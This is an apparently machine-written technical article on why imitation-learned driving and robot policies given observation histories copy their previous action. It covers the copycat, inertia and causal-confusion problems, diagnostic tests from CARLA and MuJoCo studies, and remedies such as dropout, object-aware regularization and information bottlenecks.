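# Remedies for imitation policies that copy their previous action

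## Why imitation policies repeat their previous action

Imitation learning builds a controller for a car or a robot from recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, dates back to the 1960s. Engineers record what the expert observed and did at each moment, then use supervised learning to train a neural network to output the expert's action for each observation. The trained network is called a policy, which is a function that takes an observation and returns an action, such as a steering angle or an amount of throttle. The expert can be a human driver, a hand-written program or another trained network. With this method, engineers don't have to write down the rules of driving, and the policy can be trained without crashing a car.

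Training typically looks for the policy π that minimizes the average of (π(oₜ) − aₜ)² over the recordings, where oₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the expert's action. The formula doesn't measure whether the vehicle arrives safely. Researchers hope that a policy that matches the expert's recorded actions closely enough will also drive like the expert.

The observation oₜ rarely contains everything the expert's decision depends on. A single camera frame does not show how fast the car is moving, whether the van ahead is pulling away or braking, or that a pedestrian who was in view a second ago is now behind a parked truck. Researchers call this partial observation. The natural remedy is to give the policy an observation history, which consists of the current frame and a few earlier ones. Even two frames a fraction of a second apart contain information about speed.

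Designers can train two plain versions of the same policy. Single-frame cloning uses only the current observation, while history cloning uses the observation history with no further precautions. History cloning has all the information that single-frame cloning has and more, yet it has driven worse in several driving tests. In many robot tests it does better than single-frame cloning but still falls far short of the expert. Much of the explanation is the copycat shortcut, a learned rule that predicts the next action from previous actions, regardless of what the scene requires.

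### A car at a traffic light

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain the shortcut with a car that waits at a red light. In a hypothetical 100-frame recording, the expert brakes through frame 60, the light turns green, and the expert applies the throttle from frame 61 on. A rule that ignores the images and outputs the expert's action from the previous frame makes 99 predictions, since frame 1 has no predecessor. It gets 98 right and is wrong only at frame 61.

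A rule that copies the expert's previous action can reach 99% accuracy and still be useless for driving. Once the rule controls the car, the previous action is its own rather than the expert's. If the car is stopped at a light with the brake on, the rule keeps outputting "brake", so the car stays stopped after the light turns green.

The training objective does not measure any of this. If braking is coded as 0 and throttle as 1, the copying rule has a mean squared error of 1/99, or about 0.010. A policy that responds to the light, but outputs 0.15 whenever the expert brakes and 0.85 whenever the expert accelerates, would set off on green. Its mean squared error is 0.0225, more than twice as large, so a procedure that compares only these two numbers would select the copying rule, which leaves the car stationary.

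### Why held-out loss does not reveal the fault

Machine learning researchers usually check a model by measuring its prediction error on recordings not used in training. This held-out loss detects overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but it does not detect copying. A new recording of the same expert at another traffic light also consists of long stretches of braking and long stretches of throttle, so the copying rule again gets 98 of 99 right. Because training loss and held-out loss are both low, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) say in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that the fault is not overfitting.

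In the recordings, the previous action came from an expert who had just looked at the scene, so it carries a good deal of information about the scene. In a closed-loop test, where the policy's actions affect what it observes next, the previous action is the policy's own output and carries only the information the policy used to choose it. This is a case of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the policy meets when it acts. Small errors cause such a shift in any cloned policy, because they add up and take the car to places the expert never visited. (DAgger addresses the shift directly by having the expert label the situations the policy reaches.) When the policy copies its previous action, the shift also breaks the correlation it relies on.

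*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained two plain cloning policies in the driving simulator CARLA, one given a history of frames and one given a single frame. History cloning had the lower held-out loss (0.0140 against 0.0146) but completed 33.0% of test drives, compared with 42.7% for single-frame cloning. Its error was larger when the expert's action changed unpredictably (0.048 against 0.042) and smaller on all other frames, which are so numerous that they determine the average. The difference in completed drives is somewhat uncertain, because the success rate of single-frame cloning had a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points.

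An earlier comparison shows a wider gap. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints results from Wang and colleagues, who tested driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy given past positions had the better held-out score (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30), and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a great deal.

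Researchers now treat this pattern as a sign of the wider problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the affected policies as having low loss on recordings but performing poorly when deployed. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), whose policy takes five frames covering a quarter of a second, similarly warns that held-out action error measures mistakes only in situations the expert reached, and that assessing competence requires a closed-loop test.

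### Two conditions for copying

In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed that the shortcut arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can also easily recover past actions from its observation history.

Driving meets the first condition almost by definition. Chuang and colleagues measured how much the action changes from one step to the next in CARLA100, a set of 100 hours of simulated driving that much of this research uses for training. Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The squared change is below 0.001 in 68.8% of steps, which means that neither number changes by more than about 0.03. It is 0.1 or more in only 9.0% of steps.

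The second condition is easier to overlook because designers seldom give the policy its previous action as an explicit input. But a network that can compare two frames from the observation history can infer what the expert did between them. If the view has rotated to the left, the expert was steering left, and if nothing has moved, the car was probably standing with the brake on. Single-frame cloning avoids this shortcut because it sees only one image, but it also can't tell how anything is moving. Even then, a speed reading can reveal information about the previous action, since a car with a speed of zero has almost certainly not been accelerating.

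To test the proposal, Wen and colleagues trained history cloning on six simulated robots. On all six, the policy's actions were easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's actions were from the expert's. The policy generally earned a smaller share of the expert's reward on tasks where this tendency was stronger. Six tasks are weak evidence for a correlation, but the failures also looked like copying. A two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some copies of a running robot never left their resting position.

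Both conditions concern whether the shortcut of copying the previous action is available. Whether the policy learns this shortcut also depends on how hard the proper solution is to learn. In 2021, Wen and colleagues expressed this as an inequality between the fraction of time steps at which the expert changes action and a good policy's error on the demonstrations. High-dimensional images and noisy demonstrations make the proper solution harder to fit, which makes copying more likely.

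### How the problem got its names

LeCun, Muller and colleagues made this argument in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005). They trained a 50-centimetre truck to steer around obstacles, using 95,000 pairs of camera images and the steering of a human driver. Their network took one pair of images at a time and had no memory. They granted that several successive frames would help it detect nearby obstacles, but decided against using them. They reasoned that because steering is smooth, the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well, and that the rate of turn is easy to infer from successive frames. They expected a network given several frames to just reproduce the current rate of turn, and wrote that "the robot would simply turn in circles." Later papers often cite this work among the reports that past frames hurt performance, but it only predicts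 the problem, with good reason, and includes no trial of a multi-frame network.

Thirteen years later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) described the same problem in a much larger system at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Their paper, *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. One of the network's inputs was a trail of dots marking the car's own past positions. The network could "cheat", they wrote, by extending the trail. In the recordings, the trail always shows the car slowing down before it stops at a stop sign, because the expert slows down, so the network might learn to stop only when it sees that slowdown. Driving on its own, it would then never begin to slow, and so would never stop. To counter this, they hid the trail in half of the training examples.

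Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named the "inertia problem". Their policy received a single image and the car's measured speed, with no earlier frames. In the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. They counted a test drive as an inertia failure if the car stayed still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours towards 100. Collecting more recordings of the same kind does not solve the problem, because they contain more stationary cars that stay stationary.

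De Haan and colleagues introduced the more general term, causal confusion (also called causal misidentification), in the same year, after a workshop version in 2018. It occurs when a cloned policy fails because it mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. In their example, a camera inside the car records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images learns to brake when the light is on. It drives worse than a policy trained with the dashboard covered, which has less information but has to rely on seeing a pedestrian instead.

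They explain this with a simple causal model. Some variables in an observation influence the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action help produce both kinds, so nuisance variables can be correlated with the next action without influencing it. This correlation is harmless, even useful, on the expert's recordings. But when the policy acts, its own choices become the previous actions, and the correlation can disappear, while the true causes remain linked to the right action.

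De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks and games. In the Atari games, they did this by printing a small symbol in the picture. With the extra input, policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the printed symbol had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score. These tests establish that a network will use the previous action when the input includes it, but not whether it will infer that action from ordinary frames. Wen and colleagues later showed with their robots that it will.

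The same authors proposed a remedy. They train one network with randomly chosen input variables hidden, so that it can act under any of the 2ⁿ hypotheses about which of the n variables are causes. They then either let the policy act under different hypotheses and favour those that earn the most reward, or ask the expert about the situations in which the hypotheses disagree most. On two low-dimensional tasks, this recovered the true causes within tens of trial runs. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate variables, and there asking the expert did not help. They said they had validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings, and Wen and colleagues judged in 2021 that it does not scale to camera images.

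In 2020, Wen and colleagues gave the name "copycat problem" to cases where the misleading variable is the previous action. Causal confusion is broader and also covers dashboard lights and anything else that correlates with the expert's choices. Inertia is the special case of the copycat problem in which the repeated action is standing still. The term "latching" also describes a policy getting stuck on its own last action.

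### Test settings and baselines

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from a handful of simulated settings. NoCrash, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced together with CARLA100, is a set of 25 driving routes in CARLA, each driven in several kinds of weather. The streets are empty, have regular traffic, or have dense traffic with many pedestrians. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time, and any collision above a fixed force ends it as a failure. Running a red light does not count as a failure unless a crash follows. The recorded expert is a program that has access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians.

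Researchers run NoCrash in two forms, one that gives the policy the car's speed along with the camera image and one that withholds the speed. History cloning gets six earlier frames in both. Wen and colleagues (2021) also trained their policies on an extra task from Codevilla and colleagues, estimating the car's speed from the image, as a partial guard against inertia. Even their two plain versions therefore include a partial remedy.

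The robot tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy moves the joints of simple bodies and earns reward for doing the task well. In one version of the tests, the policy receives the joint positions but not velocities or external forces. In the other, it receives only a 128×128-pixel image of the robot. History cloning receives two successive observations in both versions. The expert is a network that learned the task by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) with nothing hidden from it.

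Single-frame cloning and history cloning are the standard baselines in all these settings. The scores below are for dense traffic in CARLA and for Walker2D, the two-legged robot.

| Setting | Single-frame cloning | History cloning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash, speed given | 42.7% of drives | 33.0% of drives | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
| NoCrash, speed withheld | 9.2% of drives | 25.7% of drives | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
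| MuJoCo, velocities hidden | reward 363 | reward 592 | Wen and colleagues, 2020 |
| MuJoCo, from images | reward 481 | reward 614 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |

History cloning loses only in the first row, where the speed reading already supplies most of what earlier frames could add. In the other rows, a policy can gain from its history and still copy its previous action. On Walker2D with velocities hidden, for example, the walker fell over its own stiff knee, and the expert's reward was 2,428, about four times that of history cloning.

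Baseline results also vary between papers. With speed withheld, dense traffic and the same number of frames, Chuang and colleagues recorded 34.1 successes in 100 drives for history cloning, compared with 25.7 reported the year before. That difference is as large as some of the gains reported for remedies, so the fair comparison for any remedy is with the baseline trained for the same paper.

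## Testing whether a policy is copying

A policy can score low in a closed-loop test for reasons other than copying, such as too little training data or a camera that misses the traffic lights. Researchers have used five tests to look for the copycat shortcut itself. The first two require the policy to act in a simulator or on a robot. The other three need only expert recordings and the trained network, so an engineer who can't safely let the policy act can start with those.

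### Comparing held-out loss with closed-loop score

Engineers can train single-frame cloning and history cloning on the same recordings, then compare their held-out losses and their scores when they act. If history cloning has the lower loss but the worse score, copying is a likely explanation. This pattern appeared in the CARLA driving simulator when the policy received the car's speed. Scores vary a lot between training runs, so one run of each policy is not enough. In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained each policy from three random starting points and ran each trained policy through the 100 test drives three times.

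Comparing held-out loss with the number of completed drives misses many cases of copying. When the speed was withheld, history cloning had the lower held-out loss (0.021 against 0.050) and also completed more drives, so the comparison did not reveal a problem. The tests below show that history cloning was copying in that setting too.

Of the six robots that Wen and colleagues tested in 2020, only Humanoid, a simulated human body, showed the warning pattern. Adding history lowered both its held-out loss, from 0.571 to 0.547, and its reward, from 587 to 565. The researchers attribute the lower reward to copying, but the standard deviations were 58 and 80, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

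It helps a little to split the held-out loss into keyframes, where the expert's past actions don't predict the next one, and all other frames. With speed withheld, history cloning had a lower error than single-frame cloning even at keyframes (0.076 against 0.111). But its error at keyframes was 5.3 times its error elsewhere, while the ratio for single-frame cloning was 2.6. Keyframes are hard for any policy, so a ratio above one doesn't show copying, but copying is a more likely explanation when the ratio doubles after the policy gains a history.

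If the expert is a program, as in CARLA, the engineer can make a stronger comparison by letting the policy drive and computing what the expert would have done at each moment. With speed given, the error of history cloning rose from 0.014 on the expert's recordings to 0.11 on its own drives. With speed withheld, it rose about 19-fold, from 0.021 to 0.40, so this version gives a warning where the plain comparison gave none. It can't identify the cause, though, because distribution shift raises the error of any cloned policy.

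### Predicting the next action from past actions

The second test measures how well a policy's actions can be predicted from its own recent actions. The engineer runs the policy, logs its actions, and trains a small two-layer network to predict each action from the previous nine, without any observations. The network's squared error on fresh runs is the action prediction error. The engineer then trains a new network in the same way on the expert's runs and compares the two errors. A lower error for the policy means that its actions are easier to extrapolate than the expert's, and perhaps more repetitive.

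On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.00107 for history cloning. The table gives these and other baseline values.

| Task and input | Expert | History cloning | Expert's error divided by policy's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, joint positions | 0.0086 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | Wen and colleagues, 2020 |
| Walker2D, joint positions | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | Wen and colleagues, 2020 |
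| HalfCheetah, joint positions | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | Wen and colleagues, 2020 |
| Hopper, images | 0.0086 | 0.0061 | 1.4 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
| Walker2D, images | 0.0247 | 0.0074 | 3.3 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
| HalfCheetah, images | 0.0981 | 0.0586 | 1.7 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
| CARLA, speed given | 0.0160 | 0.0097 | 1.7 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |
| CARLA, speed withheld | 0.0160 | 0.0074 | 2.2 | Wen and colleagues, 2021 |

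History cloning's actions are more predictable than the expert's in every row. The last row is the CARLA setting in which neither held-out loss nor driving score indicated a problem.

A low error is not a fault in itself, because smooth control can be correct. A car on an empty, straight road, for example, should keep its throttle roughly constant. The test therefore compares the policy with an expert on the same task instead of using a fixed threshold. Even then, a policy can be smoother than its expert without driving worse, if the expert was making small corrections that didn't matter.

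The policy and the expert also visit different situations. A car stuck at a green light produces predictable actions whatever made it stop, so a low prediction error can be a result of the failure as well as a clue to its cause. A high error doesn't show that the policy works well either, since steering at random would also produce one.

### The averaging objection

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, offered another explanation for these numbers. Suppose the expert's actions vary randomly, so that in the same situation it sometimes steers slightly left and sometimes slightly right. A policy trained to minimize squared error will learn the average and go straight. Its actions will be steadier than the expert's and easier to predict from past actions, even though the policy isn't copying them.

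The reviewer proposed running the same test on single-frame cloning as a control. A single-frame policy also averages out noise, but it has no earlier frames from which to infer its previous action. If its actions were harder to predict than those of history cloning, the difference would have to come from the history.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues accepted the point but changed the control. They thought it was unfair to compare history cloning with ordinary single-frame cloning, which has less information, so they gave the single-frame policy the robot's full state, including the velocities and forces that they hid from history cloning. On Hopper, this policy's action prediction error was 0.00255, between the expert's 0.0086 and history cloning's 0.00107. They concluded that the copycat problem was real in these tasks. The reviewer was satisfied, and the meta-review noted a general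 consensus that the reply had addressed the major concerns.

Their results also support the reviewer's point. On Hopper, about 80% of the drop in error from the expert to history cloning also appeared in the control, a policy cloned without history. The share was about 95% on HalfCheetah and slightly more than half on Ant, a four-legged robot. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the two cloned policies were practically tied. Humanoid was the only environment where nearly all of the drop depended on history, with errors of 0.693 for the expert, 0.632 for the control and 0.018 for history cloning.

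So history does make policies more predictable on most of these robots, but the raw gap between policy and expert can greatly overstate the effect. The full-state policy is also an imperfect control, because velocities carry some information about the force the robot has just applied. That policy may therefore copy a little too, which would make copying look less important than it is. The test should include a policy without history as a third comparison.

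### Freezing the history

A more direct approach is to alter the policy's input and see whether its decision changes. Chuang and colleagues took moments from held-out CARLA recordings when the car was moving and the policy, given the true history, chose to keep driving. They replaced all six earlier frames with copies of the current frame and ran the policy again. This left the current view unchanged but made the car appear to have been standing still.

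A copying policy should infer that it has been stationary and remain so. A policy that responds to the scene should drive on if the road is clear, because even a stationary car ought to set off when nothing is in its way. The score is the share of moments at which the decision changes from driving to stopping:

N(v > 0, π(õ) > 0, π(õ′) = 0) / N(v > 0, π(õ) > 0)

Here N is the number of moments, v is the car's speed, õ is the true history, õ′ is the frozen one, and π is the policy's choice of whether to drive. The share was 40.88% for history cloning and between 16% and 23% for two policies with remedies. Single-frame cloning would automatically score zero because the test doesn't change its input, so a score of zero does not imply good driving.

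Averaging can't explain this result, because the same trained network produces both decisions and whatever noise it averaged out in training is the same in both. Only the earlier frames differ, and changing them switches the decision from "drive" to "stop". This is good evidence that the history controls many of the policy's decisions to drive, but it comes from CARLA and doesn't show how much of the predictability on the six robots was due to copying.

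A policy may also depend on history for reasons other than copying. The policies in this experiment had no speed reading, so earlier frames were their only direct evidence of motion. If a car is following a van at a safe distance, freezing the history makes both vehicles seem stationary, and waiting behind a stationary van may be right. Chuang and colleagues describe the test moments as ones in which the car had no need to stop, but their formula selects moments using only the car's speed and the policy's original decision, not what is in view.

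The frozen history is also an unusual input. In expert recordings, nearly identical consecutive frames usually occur when the car has a reason to wait, such as a red light or a queue, and rarely on a clear road in the middle of a block. A network's output can be unreliable for combinations that were not in its training data, so some of the 40.88% may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than to copying the last action.

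Engineers could reduce both problems by counting only moments when nothing is close ahead and any traffic light is green. They could also run the policy on real recordings of the expert setting off from a standstill, where the earlier frames are naturally almost identical. A copying policy should still fail to move. Neither check would reveal copied steering, since the test measures only whether the car stops.

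### Recovering the previous action from the policy's features

A policy network turns its observations into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the action from them. In the fourth test, an engineer leaves the trained policy unchanged, runs it on expert recordings and saves the features. A separate small network, called a probe, learns to predict the expert's previous action from these features. If its error on new recordings is low, the features contain the information about the previous action that a policy needs to copy it.

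The raw error is hard to interpret because successive actions are so similar that any features good for predicting the current action will also predict the previous one fairly well. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the probe the expert's current action along with the features, and compared it with a probe that received only the current action. On Hopper, the current action alone gave an error of 0.0050. Adding the features of history cloning reduced it to 0.00038, about a thirteenth, so these features contained a great deal of information about the previous action that the current action didn't contain.

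In CARLA, Chuang and colleagues trained a probe on the features alone and got an error of 0.0483 for history cloning. They did not report the error a probe could achieve from the current action alone, so the number is mainly useful for comparing policies trained on the same recordings. Their remedied policies had higher errors than history cloning.

A low probe error shows that the chosen layer contains information about the previous action, but the later layers that compute the next action may not use it. Some of that information may also be there for a good reason, since a policy that compares frames to estimate its speed will pick up some trace of the previous action. A high probe error doesn't rule out copying, because the probe may be too weak to find the information, or the information may reach the output by a route that bypasses the chosen layer.

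The probe alone does not answer the averaging objection, because a policy could hold the previous action in its features and still be steady because of averaging. The probe is stronger evidence when combined with the frozen history. In CARLA, the probe found the previous action in the features of history cloning, and changing the earlier frames changed the policy's decisions. For the robots, comparison with a policy that has no history is still the best evidence of how much averaging matters.

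### Measuring dependence with a kernel statistic

In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, turned the idea of copying into a statistical condition. Once we know the expert's current action, the expert's previous action should tell us nothing more about what the policy does:

policy's aₜ ⊥ expert's aₜ₋₁ | expert's aₜ

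The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". For example, the moments when the expert brakes can be split into those where it was already braking one step earlier and those where it was still using the throttle. If the policy brakes equally hard in both groups, it meets the condition for braking. If it brakes more gently in the second group, information about the past action is influencing its choice.

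Real actions are continuous, so the expert seldom repeats exactly the same one, and there are no neat groups to compare. Seo and colleagues therefore used a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. Moments with similar expert actions can then stand in for moments with identical ones. The full name of their statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion, or HSCIC:

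HSCIC(X, Y | Z = z) = ‖μ(XY | z) − μ(X | z) ⊗ μ(Y | z)‖²

X is the policy's action, Y is the expert's previous action, and Z is the expert's current action. Each μ represents a probability distribution as a point in a space of functions. The first term describes how X and Y occur together when Z has the value z, and the second describes how they would occur together if they were independent given that value. The statistic is the squared distance between the two terms, averaged over the recordings. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if X and Y are independent given Z.

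To run the test, an engineer feeds held-out expert histories to the policy, records its actions, and computes a table of pairwise similarities for each of the three quantities. A closed formula then gives the estimate without training another network. Seo and colleagues used Gaussian kernels with a bandwidth σ² of 1 and a regularization constant of 10⁻⁵. These settings need to stay the same for every policy being compared.

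For history cloning with two frames, the estimates were 0.0178 on Hopper, 0.0401 on HalfCheetah, 0.0544 on Walker2D and 0.0601 on Ant. With four frames they were 0.0163, 0.0402, 0.0528 and 0.0594. The scale depends on the task, so these values don't mean that the Ant policy copies more than the Hopper policy. A policy that matched the expert perfectly would have a true value of zero, although an estimate from limited data might not be. The other policies tested, including the paper's own remedy, all came within 5% of history cloning on the same task. Engineers would need several training runs to know whether such a small difference is meaningful.

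History cloning was trained on seven amounts of data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five runs for each, to test whether the statistic tracks performance. Higher dependence went with lower scores on all four robots, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.93. These correlations are strong, but a policy trained on 1,000 examples is worse in many ways, so the lack of data could have raised the statistic and lowered the score without one causing the other.

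Seo and colleagues suggest that overfitting raises the statistic when data are scarce. This is a different problem from the copying in CARLA, where inertia failures became more common with more data. The statistic probably rises with poor fit as well as with copying, so it is safer to compare policies trained on the same amount of data.

The averaging objection applies here too. Suppose an expert means to hold the wheel at 0.10 but their hand shakes a little. Two successive recorded actions then give a better estimate of the intended angle than the current one alone. If a policy has learned to output the intended angle, its output will be statistically related to the expert's previous action, even after we account for the current one. The policy would therefore fail the condition because it steers better than the expert did in the recordings.

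Some useless policies also pass the test. Seo and colleagues point out that constant actions and random actions both meet the condition, because neither depends on anything the expert did. A policy that never moves the car would have a true value of zero, so a low value is a good sign only if the policy also does well in a closed-loop test.

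## Withholding past frames and speed

A policy can't copy its previous action if it can't infer that action from its inputs, so the simplest remedy is to withhold the inputs that reveal it. Engineers can remove the earlier frames, hide them in some of the training examples, or limit how much information the network's features carry. All three methods also remove information that the policy may need, and how much this hurts performance depends on what the current observation already contains.

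### One frame and a speedometer

In the dense NoCrash tests that Wen and colleagues ran in 2021, removing the speed input hurt single-frame cloning far more than history cloning. The share of successful drives fell from 42.7% to 9.2% for single-frame cloning and from 33.0% to 25.7% for history cloning.

Wen and colleagues believe that the earlier frames in this benchmark mostly add information about the car's own speed, which a speedometer also provides. The CARLA100 recordings come largely from light traffic, where the current image lacks little else of importance. With the speed reading, their own remedy, which kept the six earlier frames and gave more weight to keyframes, reached only 43.4%, about the same as a single frame.

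This result may not hold on busier roads, because a speedometer measures only the speed of its own car. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) notes that a car-following network given several frames can degrade into holding its current speed whatever the car in front does, but that a network given one frame has no information about the speed of the car in front.

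Most of the simulated robots have no direct measure of speed once their joint velocities are hidden. In 2020 tests by Wen and colleagues, single-frame cloning earned a reward of −38 on HalfCheetah, compared with 820 for history cloning and 1,336 for the expert. The two cloning methods scored nearly the same on Hopper (275 and 293) and Humanoid, far below the expert on both. A policy needs history when two situations look the same in the current input but call for different actions. If a sensor can tell them apart, adding it is usually safer than adding past frames.

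### Speed as a shortcut of its own

Giving the policy a speed reading brings back the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce it by training the network to estimate the car's speed as well as output the controls, with a separate branch for each task. Errors in the speed estimate also adjust the image network that both branches share, so its features have to include visual cues that predict speed, such as free road ahead, a bend or a traffic light. The control branch can then use these cues instead of relying only on the speed reading.

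The branch can learn how fast the expert usually drives in a given scene, but not how fast the car is going, because a single image doesn't show that. The expert's usual speed is close to what the policy needs when the car is stopped at a green light. The table gives the percentage of NoCrash drives completed with and without the branch.

| Traffic | Training town, without | Training town, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
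|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The policy with the branch did better in all six conditions, although by only two points in regular traffic in the new town. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained one model twelve times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. They also compared two models that differed only in their seed. One had more collisions, while the other often stopped when there was no danger and ran out of time.

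They still saw cases of inertia and described the branch as "not a final solution". The branch also doesn't stop a policy from inferring its last action from earlier frames. In CARLA, history cloning still copied the previous action even with the branch's extra task.

### Hiding the history at random

Bansal and colleagues kept the car's past positions as an input but hid them in half of the training examples. These positions cover the last eight seconds and are drawn in their own image. Separate images show the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and the recent positions of other vehicles.

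This form of dropout suits their design because the car's past motion sits in a single input channel, so erasing that channel removes the evidence of the previous action and keeps all the information about the road and the other vehicles. But the network also gets the car's speed from that channel. Without it, the predicted next position spreads out along the road, covering a range of possible speeds.

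Bansal and colleagues included the dropout in every version of the network they tested, so their paper doesn't show how much the dropout helped. The simplest version stopped correctly at stop signs and red lights, but it hit a parked car about half the time and never recovered when it started off-centre on a curve. They also ran the final version through 20 scenes with and without the stop sign drawn, and it behaved correctly in all of them. That is good evidence that this network responds to the sign rather than to its own slowing down, but it doesn't show that the dropout is the reason.

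*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still cited this dropout as an example of how researchers deal with copying. The results are much worse when past motion is not a separate input. Wen and colleagues added a dropout layer to the earlier camera frames in CARLA. With the speed reading, their policy completed 34.0% of dense drives, compared with 33.0% for history cloning without dropout. Without the speed reading, the figures were 25.3% and 25.7%, so the layer made no measurable difference.

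Withholding past frames often lowered reward on the robots. With velocities hidden, reward fell from 592 to 283 on Walker2D and from 1,750 to 830 on Ant. With image inputs, it fell from 615 to 96 on HalfCheetah. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the form of the input, since in their tests the previous action has to be worked out from whole past observations rather than read from one place.

In a camera frame, the evidence of a left turn is spread over thousands of pixels. Standard dropout blanks individual values at random, so a network can probably still detect the turn from the rest. Blanking whole frames would hide the turn, but it would also hide whether a van ahead is braking.

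Another weakness of dropout, which also applies to the trail of dots, is that it penalizes copying only in training examples where the history is missing. In the rest, copying still predicts the expert's action very well. A large enough network can learn to use the scene when the history is hidden and to copy when it is visible, so it may still copy on the road, where the history is always visible.

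### Hiding whole objects

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, looked for a way to hide a misleading part of an image without knowing in advance where it is. They began with the Atari game Pong, where a policy trained on ordinary screens scored 3.1, but −15.6 when they covered the scoreboard, so it had been relying on the score display. A policy trained with the scoreboard covered scored about 16 whether the scoreboard was visible or covered.

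Their method, OREO, has two stages:

1. They train an image-compression network called a VQ-VAE on the expert's screens. It divides each image into a grid and assigns every cell the closest of 512 learned codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. They train the policy while switching off each code with probability 0.5. Every cell with that code disappears from the policy's features at once, so a paddle or a number vanishes as a whole.

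The second stage minimizes −log π(aₜ | f(sₜ) ⊙ Mₜ), where f(sₜ) is the grid of features for image sₜ, Mₜ is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two cell by cell. Ordinary dropout differs only in Mₜ, which switches off each unit independently, so the surrounding units still reveal most of an object.

OREO was tested on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen as a number, a setup taken from de Haan and colleagues. The policy received one frame. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2%, ordinary dropout 79.0%, a variant that drops square blocks 91.7%, and OREO 105.6%. The medians were much closer, at 44.1% for plain cloning and 51.2% for OREO, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average.

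Park and colleagues also ran the games without the printed action, which helps isolate OREO's effect on copying. Without it, plain cloning averaged 82.0% and OREO 114.9%, so printing the action lowered plain cloning's score by 8.8 points and OREO's by 9.3. Because OREO improved play by about the same amount in both conditions, its gain seems to come from better use of images in general, including less reliance on features such as scoreboards, and isn't evidence that OREO stops a policy from using its last action.

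A smaller experiment with four stacked frames supports this reading. On eight games, again with the printed action, plain cloning averaged 62.3% and OREO averaged 87.4%. With a single frame, both averages on the same games were higher, at 70.8% for plain cloning and 100.1% for OREO.

In CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised success from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. Ordinary dropout reached 59% and 26%. The four-point gap between the two methods on routes with moving obstacles is too small to mean much over four training runs. OREO works only on images, roughly doubles the training time, and lost its advantage over the simpler forms of dropout with only five demonstrations.

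### Limiting what the features carry

An information bottleneck charges the network for every bit of information that it passes on. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observation history into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. Instead of a fixed value for each feature, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The penalty, added to the usual imitation loss, is

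λ · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)) = (λ/2) · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum runs over the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A feature with mean 0 and spread 1 for every observation adds no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. To pass information on, the encoder has to move the mean or narrow the spread, and both raise the penalty. Training should therefore keep only information that reduces the imitation error by more than it raises the weighted penalty.

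Used alone, the bottleneck raised reward on Walker2D with hidden velocities from 592 to 962. HalfCheetah went from 820 to 1,260, close to the expert's 1,336, and Hopper and Ant also improved. The gain on Humanoid was within the variation between runs, and Reacher got slightly worse. (Adding a second network that removes traces of the previous action took Walker2D further, to 1,296.)

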